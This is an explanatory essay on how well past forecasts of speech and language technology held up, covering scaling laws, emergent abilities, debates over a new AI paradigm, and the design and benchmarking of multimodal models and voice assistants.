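Forecasts about speech and language technology go back to at least 1960, and many are now old enough to score. People have predicted fairly well how much a method already in use will improve, but they have been much worse at predicting which method would replace it. That difficulty is to be expected, because the point at which one method overtakes another shifts whenever researchers tune one of them better or get new hardware.

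### Which method comes next

Kenneth Church made one of the few explicit forecasts of the order in which approaches would dominate. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2007), he described research as swinging between empiricism (data) and rationalism (theory) about every twenty years, and for the 2010s he wrote "A Return to Rationalism?"

Church expected his generation's successes to end because researchers in the 1990s had picked the easy problems, which simple models such as trigrams could handle using a word's near neighbours. Noam Chomsky had pointed out in the 1950s that such models miss connections between distant words, for example when a long clause separates a subject from its verb. Church thought the next generation would have to deal with those cases. He also complained that textbooks had dropped the theorists' objections, so students would have to rediscover them.

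Church had little evidence for a regular cycle. Surveys of conference papers supported the shift towards data-driven methods after 1988, but he said that he had drawn the longer oscillation "to make a point" and had not fitted it to any data.

The return to theory never came, as Michael points out. Church was right that trigrams handled distant words poorly, but researchers overcame this weakness with neural networks trained on more data instead of with grammars. The critics of statistical speech recognition in 1985–93 had made a similar mistake when they predicted that progress would slow and proposed a return to rules.

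In *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, Church and Liberman (2021) described the 2010s as a third period of empiricism, based on deep networks. Young researchers had rebelled against their teachers, as Church expected, but they had done so by reviving neural networks. Church and Liberman now called the pendulum an unfortunate metaphor, because several approaches usually coexist and the next dominant one is already visible in some marginal community. Reading notes on *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* quote a later remark that the forecast was "not exactly a prediction, but more of a plea for inclusiveness".

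DARPA made a comparable forecast in 2017. John Launchbury, who directed its information technology office, divided AI into three waves. The first was hand-coded knowledge, and the second was statistical learning, including deep networks. In the third, systems would build explanatory models of what they dealt with. A program might recognise a handwritten digit by modelling how a hand draws it, and so need one or two examples instead of tens of thousands.

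Large language models soon did part of what Launchbury wanted. From 2020, a user could give one a few examples of a new task and often get a reasonable attempt at the next case. Launchbury had expected this ability to come from building in explanatory models, but engineers achieved it by training second-wave networks on far more text.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton divided the same history by its source of data. Their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* describes an era of simulation, which produced the game-playing programs, and an era of human data, which produced language models. They expect a third era in which systems learn mainly by acting in the world and observing the results. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

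It is too early to score this forecast, which has no date. Training by trial and error has become a larger part of building language models, as Silver and Sutton expected, but developers still start from human text. The forecast is also hard to compare with the others because each divides the past differently. Language models belong to DARPA's second wave, Church and Liberman's third empiricism, and Silver and Sutton's second era, so what a forecaster expects next depends on which sequence they extend.

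### When it will come

In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider estimated that significant speech recognition would arrive by 1965, according to Communications of the ACM. This was too optimistic. *Machine recognition of human language* correctly predicted in the mid-1960s that continuous speech would remain unsolved for the rest of the decade.

John Pierce gave no date in his 1969 attack on speech recognition, writing only that general-purpose recognition "seems far away" (quoted in IEEE's 2021 slide history of the field). He also made the stronger claim that a machine to type out general speech was "simply impossible" unless it had an intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable to a native speaker's (quoted in Liberman's obituary, *Fred Jelinek*).

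The first general-purpose commercial dictation system appeared 28 years later, so "far away" was a good forecast. The dictation systems of the 1990s worked without anything like a native speaker's intelligence, which made "impossible" a bad forecast, but Pierce was right that a recogniser would need some knowledge of which words were likely as well as the sound.

Pierce was also influential enough to affect the outcome he predicted. Liberman believes that his letter had a devastating effect on the field, and that for about a decade most American companies and universities outside IBM either worked only on small problems or avoided speech recognition. DARPA's 1971 programme was an exception. Any assessment of Pierce's forecast has to allow for the possibility that speech recognition took longer partly because of it.

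Raj Reddy erred in the other direction, predicting in 1976 that a $20,000 system for connected speech would be possible within ten years. Reddy and two colleagues later acknowledged that it took longer, but the eventual systems cost far less and by the 2010s were included free with phones. The three also forecast that machines would match and then exceed human speech recognition in everyday situations within another 40 years, or by the early 2050s.

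Surveys give a better record than individual guesses because they repeat the same questions. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) reports five surveys of researchers at a leading speech recognition workshop. For each statement on a list, respondents gave the year it would become true or answered "never". The table shows the median answers.

| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
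|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most new PCs come with dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
| Voice recognition is common at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Recognition equals an average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
| A caller can talk to a machine for ten minutes without noticing | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |
| Most recognisers have abandoned n-grams | not asked | 2100 | 2045 | 2030 | 2030 |
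| Most recognisers have abandoned hidden Markov models | not asked | 2040 | 2033 | 2025 | 2025 |
| All twelve original statements | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |
| Number of respondents | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |

In the twelve years between the 1997 and 2009 surveys, the overall median predicted date moved eighteen years later. The organisers found the 1997 answers so pessimistic that they kept them out of the open literature, fearing the effect on funding agencies. In 2009, newcomers and people with long experience of the field were equally optimistic. After 2009, the predicted dates drew closer, and the share of "never" answers to the original statements fell from 28% in 2009 to 2% in 2021. The last survey had only 21 respondents, so its medians are the least reliable.

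Respondents predicted new uses too early and changes of method too late. In 1997 they thought most new computers would come with dictation within three years. In 2003, 41% thought most recognisers would never stop using hidden Markov models, and the median predicted date for the change was 2040. Even in 2009, about two years before deep networks displaced Gaussian mixtures, the median was 2033. But end-to-end systems had the best results on most benchmarks by 2021.

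One likely reason is that new uses depend on customers, who may prefer a keyboard even when dictation works. Predicting a change of method posed a different problem, because the respondents were experts in the existing method and had seen neural networks fall short of it for twenty years.

AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still have the best results on most language-processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that one will. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the network design behind most large language models. With less than four weeks left, Frankle looks almost certain to win, because no clearly different design has taken the lead. Some developers now mix the transformer's attention layers with layers that need less computation, and Rush could dispute whether these hybrids count.

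### How well a method will perform

Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu made an early systematic study of scaling in 2017. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on increasing amounts of data, and found a similar curve in all four:

error = a × N^(−b)

The error follows the formula aN^(−b), where N is the amount of data and a and b are fitted to the results. For speech, b was about 0.3, so ten times as much data halved the error. For predicting the next word in a text, b was only about 0.07, so ten times as much data cut the error by about 15%. The formula doesn't hold at either extreme. With very little data a network does hardly better than guessing, and with enough data the error levels off because some of it is unavoidable, as when traffic noise drowns out a word.

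Baidu's earlier results for Deep Speech 2 show how such a forecast might have gone. The system's error on ordinary speech fell from 29.2% with 120 hours of recordings to 13.8% with 1,200. A curve through those two points predicts 6.5% for 12,000 hours, but the actual figure was 8.5%. A curve through the results for 1,200 and 2,400 hours predicts 8.0%. Such forecasts are more accurate when the small experiments are already in the range where the curve holds.

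Language model developers have since made such forecasts across much larger increases in scale. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, its researchers accurately forecast the model's final error at predicting text, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

Researchers have also drawn wrong conclusions from scaling laws. In 2020 OpenAI researchers concluded that developers with more computation should spend most of it on larger models. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model, and their model with 70 billion parameters outperformed one with 280 billion trained with about the same computation. Both groups had fitted smooth curves to careful experiments, but their results differed partly because OpenAI's researchers had not adjusted one training setting to the length of each run.

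### Smooth errors and sudden abilities

Even when people can forecast a model's error, they may not be able to predict what it will be able to do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as adding or multiplying large numbers, on which small language models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities "emergent" and noted that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models.

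Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness often came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as right only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time almost never succeeds:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tasks occurred under two scoring rules, one of which gave no credit for nearly correct answers. When they scored some of the same tasks by how close the answers were, the jumps mostly disappeared. Speech researchers had seen a milder version of this effect by 1975, when Dragon got 83% of words right but 49% of complete utterances.

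The jumps still matter, since a user who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from eight correct digits out of ten. But a forecaster can often predict a jump by tracking a finer measure. There may be exceptions. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that some abilities stayed at the level of guessing until a model's error at predicting text fell below a certain point, even with finer scoring.

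### Do trends run through changes of method?

A scaling law describes one method, whereas a longer trend, such as the best error rate each year, includes changes of method. A forecaster who extends the longer trend assumes that the next change of method will continue it.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined how often technological trends jump. For each new record, its researchers calculated how many years ahead of the previous trend it was. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, an invention that raises it to 800 today brings 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

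By April 2020, AI Impacts had studied 37 trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its previous pace, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph and nuclear weapons. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump, but AI Impacts had looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so the share among technologies in general is probably lower.

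Neither of the project's AI cases showed a jump as large as ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition fell by two or three percentage points in the year before AlexNet, which then cut it by about ten. That was roughly four years' progress in one year, though the earlier trend was very short. The ratings of the best chess programs showed no large jump between 1984 and 2018, but the project's data cover only programs that people could run at home and do not include AlphaZero.

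For conversational speech, the error rate on Switchboard calls fell from roughly 40% in 1996 to about 14% in the early 2010s, a relative decline of about 7% a year. At that pace, reaching the 5.8% that Microsoft reported in 2016 would have taken another twelve or thirteen years, but with neural networks it took about five. The test calls differed, so this comparison is approximate, but it suggests that neural networks made the error rate fall faster for several years rather than drop in one large jump.

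Some of the jumps Grace studied came from steady progress that the measured trend didn't show. Aeroplanes improved steadily from 1903, but they couldn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When that happened in 1919, the record rose about fourfold. Grace thinks a careful observer who watched rockets improve could have predicted a similar jump from intercontinental missiles. Neural speech recognition was easier to foresee than either, because researchers could measure its error rate long before it outperformed other methods.

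Nuclear weapons are a harder case for forecasters. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first atomic bombs had about 4,500 times its power. They used a newly discovered physical process that nobody could have found by studying the trend in chemical explosives.

Recent work on language models suggests that a smooth trend can hide one very large change of method. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model of a given quality 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small model one at a time. Together with published results, these tests accounted for less than a 100-fold reduction.

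Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the remainder to a single step, the switch to transformers from an older design that reads text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage is modest in small models and grows with computation. Hestness and colleagues had found in 2017 that a better model lowered the error curve without making it steeper. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the transformer is an exception, and a researcher who compared the two designs only on a small computer would have badly underestimated it.

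### Scott Alexander and Lindy's law

Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus argue that language models will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. They think AGI needs a new paradigm. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), the essayist Scott Alexander replied that even if they are right, the new paradigm could come soon.

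He relied on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for t years will probably last about t more. Suppose the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the period between one great advance and the next. If the latest advance is t years old, the chance that no equal advance comes within x more years is

t / (t + x)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. The chance of no equal advance within nine more years is 9/18, or 50%. Within three years it is 9/12, or 75%, so the chance of an equal advance by about 2029 is 25%. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, and the same calculation gives a 25% chance of something equally important within about five years.

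The assumption about the present is weaker than it looks. Hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures led speech recognition from about 1988 to 2011. In 1990 the formula would have given a 50% chance that something would replace them within two years. In 2009, shortly before deep networks replaced them, it would have given 9%. The formula is right on average over the whole period, as it would be for a period of any length, but it gives the lowest chance of replacement just before a method is replaced. It is suited to someone who knows only the method's age.

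The answer also depends on which advances count as equally important. Alexander's own list of landmarks includes models that reason step by step, which he dates to 2024. If that advance ranks with the transformer, the probability of another within eight months would be 25%. Counting only neural networks, their multi-layer form, deep learning and the transformer gives four advances in about 75 years. If advances arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of one within three years is about 15%. Alexander's 25% is therefore a reasonable but rough middle figure.

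A bigger problem for his argument is that an advance as important as the transformer might not be the one AGI requires. LeCun or Marcus could reply that several such advances are still missing. If they came every nine years on average, the chance of at least one within three years would be 28%, and the chance of two would be under 5%.

New methods can also take decades to come into use. Neural networks took more than twenty years to lead in speech recognition, and convolutional networks took 23 years to go from recognizing digits to recognizing photographs. Alexander answers that the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went mostly to building larger models, and that companies now have the computers to scale up a new idea quickly. This is plausible, since slow hardware caused much of the earlier delay. But today's chips suit transformers, and a method that needs different chips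 could still be delayed.

Alexander's main forecast, which does not depend on Lindy's law, is that companies will keep scaling language models for as long as this works. He expects them to turn to rival ideas only if scaling stops working, after which progress would resume at about the same rate. He would therefore extrapolate the existing trend even if a new paradigm lies ahead.

### Steven Byrnes and a sudden new paradigm

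Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks extrapolation will fail. In 2025 he argued that language models will not scale to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, and that a different kind of learning algorithm will get there abruptly. His case runs roughly as follows:

1. The human brain proves that such an algorithm exists. One design, without modification, invented farming, science and rockets.
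2. The algorithm must be fairly simple, because it has to fit in the genome. Much of it is probably in the cortex, which repeats a similar structure throughout.
3. Language models get most of their power by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but limits how far they can go.
4. A brain-like system would have to work out everything for itself, so it would look unimpressive until it was nearly complete.
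5. Once it could do anything that language models can't, a little more work would make it superhuman.

Byrnes estimates that step 5 would take between zero and 30 person-years of work and no more than two years. He also guesses that one gaming graphics processor would be enough to train a system to human level. Curves fitted to language models would then be useless as a guide, because the new algorithm would have its own curve. He concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that can make a lot of money, but gives wheeled suitcases as an example of a simple idea that took people a long time to put into practice.

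Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, gave the most detailed reply in the comments. He expects any new paradigm to appear first in a weak version, which researchers would combine with language models, making it part of the existing trend. He also thinks it would probably work on very large computers long before anyone could run it on a gaming processor. Language models have a simple core too, which he thinks would fit in a 30-page guide, but they still took years to develop.

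Byrnes also compared the new paradigm to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player but very little more to surpass every human. Greenblatt answered that Go programs took years to pass through the human range, and estimated that going from a skilled player to far beyond the best one takes 30 to 300 times more computation. Another commenter argued that evolution works by small useful steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of parts that are each useful on their own. A different commenter replied that people who copy a steam engine piece by piece may find that nothing works until they add the last piece, and that the same could happen with the brain.

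Greenblatt gave about a 10% chance that a sudden jump worth at least two years of progress would occur before AI can fully automate AI research. He gave about a 3% chance to Byrnes's extreme case, in which a small team with little computing power goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks.

The history of speech recognition supports Greenblatt's view. Neural networks were used inside hidden Markov models for two decades before they became the leading method, and end-to-end systems were measurably worse than hybrids before overtaking them. The evidence on transformers also supports this view, because their advantage grew with computation. But these were all methods for recognising speech or predicting text, and Byrnes is predicting something closer to the discovery of nuclear fission. The record of gradual change makes such a discovery unlikely but doesn't rule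 it out.

Events have gone against one part of Byrnes's forecast. He expected language models to remain useful tools for researchers and never to work as researchers themselves. He used the Riemann hypothesis, then an unsolved problem in mathematics, to illustrate how long an insight can elude people. AI helped prove it in November 2026. Byrnes could fairly answer that proving a stated theorem is a narrower task than his main example, founding a company and building it up over years without human help.

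Forecasters who published dates in late 2026 mostly expect AI to speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Its main evidence, in its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company. Such forecasts can allow for a new paradigm because, as Alexander also argues, faster research should find one sooner. That depends on today's systems being able to do the searching, which Byrnes denies. Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in a November debate.

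## How multimodal systems have been built

Premise 4 is that whatever caused the changes of method in speech recognition and other domains also affects multimodal systems. The premise would be easier to believe if these systems had already passed through the same three stages. Researchers have been combining speech, pictures and gestures since at least 1980, which is long enough to check whether they have.

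### Pointing and lip-reading

In 1980 Richard Bolt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described "Put-That-There", a system for arranging coloured shapes on a wall-sized screen. The user wore a position sensor, pointed at the screen and spoke commands such as "put that there". A hand-written rule combined the speech and the pointing. When the speech recogniser detected the word "that", the program checked where the user was pointing and selected the nearest shape. When the recogniser detected "there", the program checked again and moved the shape to that spot.

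Only the step that combined speech and pointing was rule-based, since the speech recogniser was a commercial product that matched words against templates of the user's voice. Speech and pointing also served separate purposes, so the system could not use pointing to correct a word that the recogniser had got wrong.

Audio-visual speech recognition uses a camera for that purpose. In a noisy room "m" and "n" sound alike, but a speaker's lips close only for "m". From the 1990s, researchers usually built such systems by extending the hidden Markov model. They gave each state one probability model for the sound and another for the shape of the lips, and multiplied the results:

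score = P(sound | state)^w × P(lips | state)^(1 − w)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the system relies on sound. Suppose the sound gives 0.4 for "m" and 0.6 for "n", while the lips give 0.9 and 0.1. If w is 0.9, "n" scores higher, by 0.50 to 0.43. If w is 0.5, "m" scores higher, by 0.60 to 0.24. Engineers lowered w in noisy conditions so that the system relied more on the lips. In 2000 a team led by IBM reported that lip features removed about a quarter of the word errors in loud babble but made little difference in quiet recordings.

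Audio-visual recognition later adopted neural networks, as ordinary speech recognition had before it. In 2016 researchers at Oxford University and DeepMind adapted the attention model Listen, Attend and Spell to take video as well as sound, and called the result Watch, Listen, Attend and Spell.

### Captions from templates and from a network

Image captioning, the task of writing a sentence that describes a picture, changed faster. The system that Girish Kulkarni and colleagues published in 2011, known as Baby Talk, worked in four steps:

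1. Detectors looked for objects such as dogs and sofas.
2. Other programs scored each object's attributes, such as "brown", and the relations between objects, such as "near".
3. A probability model combined these scores with statistics on which words go together in ordinary text, and chose the most probable set of labels.
4. The program inserted the labels into sentence templates, producing captions along the lines of "The brown dog is near the red sofa."

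Baby Talk combined rules and statistics. Its captions were stiff and could mention only things that someone had built a detector for.

In 2015 Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at Google used a neural network for the whole captioning task. One part of the network turned the photograph into a list of numbers, and another wrote the caption a word at a time. They adapted the design from neural translation, replacing the foreign sentence with a picture. On one set of photographs the network scored 59 on a version of BLEU, compared with 25 for Baby Talk and about 69 for people.

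Even this network reused an image component that the engineers had first trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Pipelines also remained competitive. In a captioning competition that year, Google tied for first place with a Microsoft system that had separate word detectors and a statistical language model.

### Contrastive training

Captioning networks learned from photographs that people had been paid to describe, which limited the amount of data. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million images that already had accompanying text on the internet. CLIP uses one encoder to turn an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and another to do the same for text, but it does not write captions. Training makes the vectors of a matching image and text similar.

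In each training step, the program takes N pairs and compares every image with all N texts. The error for image i is

errorᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / (exp(sᵢ₁ / τ) + … + exp(sᵢₙ / τ)) ]

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and text j, and τ is a learned number that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The fraction in brackets is the probability the model gives the correct text. Suppose a batch has three pairs, and a photograph of a dog has values of s / τ of 3 for "a dog on a sofa", 1 for "a red bus" and 0 for "a bowl of soup". The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the correct text gets a probability of 84%. Training adjusts both encoders to raise that probability. CLIP also makes the same calculation in the other direction, choosing an image for each text, and averages the two errors. Researchers call this contrastive training because the model learns by contrasting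 the right match with wrong ones.

A user can classify a photograph with CLIP by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". CLIP classified 76% of ImageNet test images correctly this way without training on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Its image encoder became a standard part of other systems because its vectors already corresponded to things people write about.

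### Connected models

A connected model joins a separately trained encoder to a language model. LLaVA, which researchers in the United States released in 2023, is a simple example:

1. The program cuts an image into 256 square patches.
2. CLIP's encoder turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers.
3. A small trained layer multiplies each vector by a table of weights, giving 5,120 numbers, the length of the vectors that the language model uses for words.
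4. The language model receives these vectors along with the user's question and predicts the answer one word fragment at a time.

The table in step 3 has about 5 million weights, while the language model has 13 billion. The researchers first trained only the table, on about 600,000 captioned images. They then trained the table and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversations and questions about images. GPT-4 had written these examples from captions and lists of object positions, without seeing the images. The training took less than a day on eight graphics processors.

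In 2022, DeepMind built Flamingo by connecting an image encoder to a language model without changing the existing weights of either. New layers inserted into the language model let it use the image vectors as it generated text. Flamingo could learn a new task from a few examples in its input, an ability that came from the language model.

Connecting trained models saves a great deal of work. However, *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) points out that an encoder left unchanged during training cannot adapt to what the language model needs. For example, an encoder trained to match photographs with short captions may discard the small print on a label, and training the language model cannot recover it.

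### Native models and how they produce images

A native multimodal model trains on all its kinds of data from the start. Meta's Chameleon, from 2024, did this by converting images into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes, which for text are words or word fragments. A separate program divided each image into 1,024 pieces and replaced each piece with the closest entry from a fixed list of 8,192 tokens. A single transformer could then predict the next token, whether it represented text or part of an image.

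This makes the model simple, but the picture loses detail when the program replaces each piece with its nearest match. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) points out that such models also depend on a pre-trained image tokeniser, so they are not entirely native.

The main alternative is diffusion, which keeps image values continuous. During training, the program mixes an image with random noise:

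mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × image

where t runs from 0, for pure noise, to 1, for the clean image. The network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the image. If one value in the image is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4, the mixture at t = 0.25 is −0.1, and the correct direction is 0.8 − (−0.4), or 1.2. Moving the remaining three quarters of the way adds 0.9 and recovers 0.8. To make a new image, the program starts from noise and takes a series of small steps in the predicted directions.

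In *Transfusion*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a single transformer to generate text by next-token prediction and images by diffusion. Image quality improved considerably faster with scale than it did when images were represented as discrete tokens. A version with 7 billion parameters generated text and images about as well as separate models of similar size.

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, built on this method and trained models on text, images and video. They found that the ideal ratio of image data to text data rises as models grow, increasing about 14-fold from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters. Although these models started with no language training, they normally used a pre-trained image encoder that stayed fixed. When the researchers gave a model raw pixels instead, it answered questions about images almost as well but generated worse images.

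### 457 models with early and late fusion

If multimodal systems are developing the way speech recognition did, models without a separate encoder should overtake models that have one. Shukor and colleagues tested this by training 457 models that take in images and text and produce text. Their early-fusion models passed image patches through one simple layer into the transformer, while their late-fusion models first processed the patches with a separate image encoder.

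The comparison used the same data and the same total computation for both kinds of model, including the encoder's share. By default, 45% of the training data was images with captions, 45% was web pages that mix text and images, and 10% was text alone. Neither kind of model started from pre-trained parts. Late fusion here refers to the network's layout, so the main experiment does not compare native models with connected models such as LLaVA.

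Shukor and colleagues fitted the results with a scaling law:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The fits for early fusion (E = 1.90, α = 0.301, β = 0.335) and late fusion (E = 1.89, α = 0.290, β = 0.338) were almost identical. In both designs, ten times as much computation lowered the error by about 11%. Early fusion was slightly better at small sizes, and the difference shrank as models grew.

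For the same amount of computation, the best early-fusion model was smaller and trained on more data, which makes it cheaper to run. It also trained faster and used less memory. With ten times the computation, the best early-fusion model would be about 3.4 times larger and trained on about three times as much data.

Using a mixture of experts made a bigger difference than removing the encoder. In such a model, some layers contain several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small learned router selects which one processes each token. With eight experts and one active at a time, the model has many more parameters but uses about the same amount of computation per token. These models had clearly lower errors than ordinary ones, especially at small sizes. Many experts in the first and last layers specialised in either text or images, while those in the middle handled both. A learned router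 also did better than a rule that sent all images to one expert and all text to another.

After further training on questions about images, the models differed little in average accuracy on five tests, scoring 46.8% for late fusion, 47.6% for early fusion and 48.2% for early fusion with experts. Another experiment came closer to testing connected models. It compared a model trained from scratch with one that started from a language model already trained on more than two trillion tokens. The model trained from scratch caught up on captions after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens, but needed up to a trillion to catch up on text and mixed web pages.

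The models had at most about 4 billion parameters. The fitted law predicted the error of an 8-billion-parameter model to within about 0.6%, but the largest models in use are far bigger. The images were also small, and larger ones would give an early-fusion model many more patches to process.

### What a pre-trained encoder is worth

Studies from 2026 compare models with and without pretrained parts more directly. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) gave half their models an image encoder that Google had already trained by a method similar to CLIP's. The other half had no encoder and learned from raw image patches. Both halves used the same range of untrained language models and the same data.

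The encoder made almost no difference to error on text. On multimodal data, models without an encoder were worse at every size tested, and the largest needed about 1.6 times as much computation to reach the same error as a model with one. But their errors fell faster with more computation. If these trends continue, models without an encoder would overtake those with one at about 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, less than a thousandth of what a leading model now uses.

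Nobody has observed this crossover, and measured crossovers in translation moved by a factor of at least 150 once researchers tuned the weaker method. The estimate also assumes that the encoder stays the same size while everything else grows, and it varies by subject. Models without an encoder had nearly caught up on science and mathematics questions, which mostly need reasoning about text and simple diagrams, but were much further behind on reading text in images and describing photographs.

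Developers also have to decide when to introduce images. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) gave every model a pre-trained encoder and the same total amount of text and captions, but varied when the captions began. The table shows results for models with 1 billion parameters. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending for a passage, and MME tests whether it can answer questions about images.

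| When captions began | Text error | Caption error | HellaSwag | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.03 | 0.97 | 48.6% | 70.6% |
| After 24,000 steps of text | 3.16 | 0.90 | 45.7% | 70.9% |
| After all the text | 5.85 | 0.87 | 31.4% | 68.4% |

Models given captions later in training predicted them better, but they lost some of their ability with text and did no better on questions about images. Their advantage on captions also shrank as models grew. The last row is an extreme case because the final phase of training contained no text, which few developers would choose. The middle row represents late fusion more fairly, and its disadvantage is modest.

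Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, estimated that a native model trained on one image token for every ten text tokens needs about 5% more computation to match a text-only model on text, and about 17% more with three image tokens for every ten. But native training also improved the models' spatial reasoning, even on questions without images.

These studies support introducing images early more strongly than they support removing the encoder. Chen and colleagues note that most current multimodal language models still have a pre-trained encoder. Developers can easily reuse an existing encoder, so they have limited reason to replace it until models without one are clearly better.

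### Three generations of voice assistant

Voice assistants provide a second test, because companies have sold both chained and direct designs. A chained assistant has a speech recogniser, a language model that writes a reply and a synthesiser that reads it aloud. A direct assistant uses a single model that takes in and produces sound.

ChatGPT's voice mode has used both designs. According to HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*, the original version chained three models, so it was slow and lost information at each step. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, used one model but still took turns with the user. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* explains that Advanced Voice Mode judged from silence whether a user had finished, so it could interrupt someone who had only paused. GPT-Live, which OpenAI introduced in July 2026, listens and speaks at the same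 time.

### Accuracy and delay

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) tested seven chained systems, three direct ones and two that take in audio directly but use a separate synthesiser. A simulated caller made requests to an airline, a healthcare personnel office and a computer help desk, using 213 scenarios with five calls each. A call counted as accurate if the system completed the task, followed the rules and spoke details such as confirmation codes correctly. A call counted as a good experience if the replies were well timed and concise and moved the conversation forward.

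| System | Design | Accurate | Good experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-3, GPT-5.4 and Sonic 3 | Chain | 50% | 1% |
| Scribe, Gemini 3 Flash and Conversational v3 | Chain | 49% | 2% |
| Whisper, Qwen3.5-27B and Voxtral | Chain | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Direct | 47% | 57% |

The chains with the best accuracy took more than five seconds on average to reply when they had to look something up or change a record. The experience figures look extreme partly because any call with a timing score below a fixed threshold counted as a failure. Direct systems were not generally more accurate, and the other two scored only 29% and 16%. They also broke the rules in more conversations.

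Accents and noise affected the chained systems more than the direct ones. When the caller had a French accent and there was coffee-shop noise in the background, the chained systems completed 19 percentage points fewer tasks on average, while the direct systems lost no more than five. A chained system's language model can't recover a confirmation code that the recogniser got wrong. Across the chained systems, accuracy in transcribing names and codes correlated with the share of tasks completed at 0.93.

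*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-Live with two chains that negotiated freight prices. Every system received the same recordings of one Mexican speaker.

| | Pipecat (chain) | LiveKit (chain) | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median delay before answering | 2.6 seconds | 3.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
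| Word error rate | 6.0% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Errors on amounts of money | 13.0% | 12.6% | 2.9% |
| Calls in which a stray "ok" led to a registered agreement | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

GPT-Live's delay was shorter than the faster chain's, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. More than half of GPT-Live's delay was the time sound took to travel through OpenAI's service and back. The chains used a small, fast language model, which probably explains why they were quicker than the most accurate chains in EVA-Bench. The systems differed more in their errors. When the caller said "ok" only to show that he was listening, the chains often treated it as an answer. Both chains used the same recogniser and their default settings, so a developer could probably prevent some of these mistakes.

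### Tone of voice

Direct models can use tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out, but Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, found little sign that this made models released in 2024 and 2025 better at recognising emotion. On recognising emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, a chain that started with Whisper scored 51.8%. Three open direct models scored between 30% and 44%, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 51.9%. Gemini was better at detecting sarcasm, scoring 68.1% to the chain's 60.0%.

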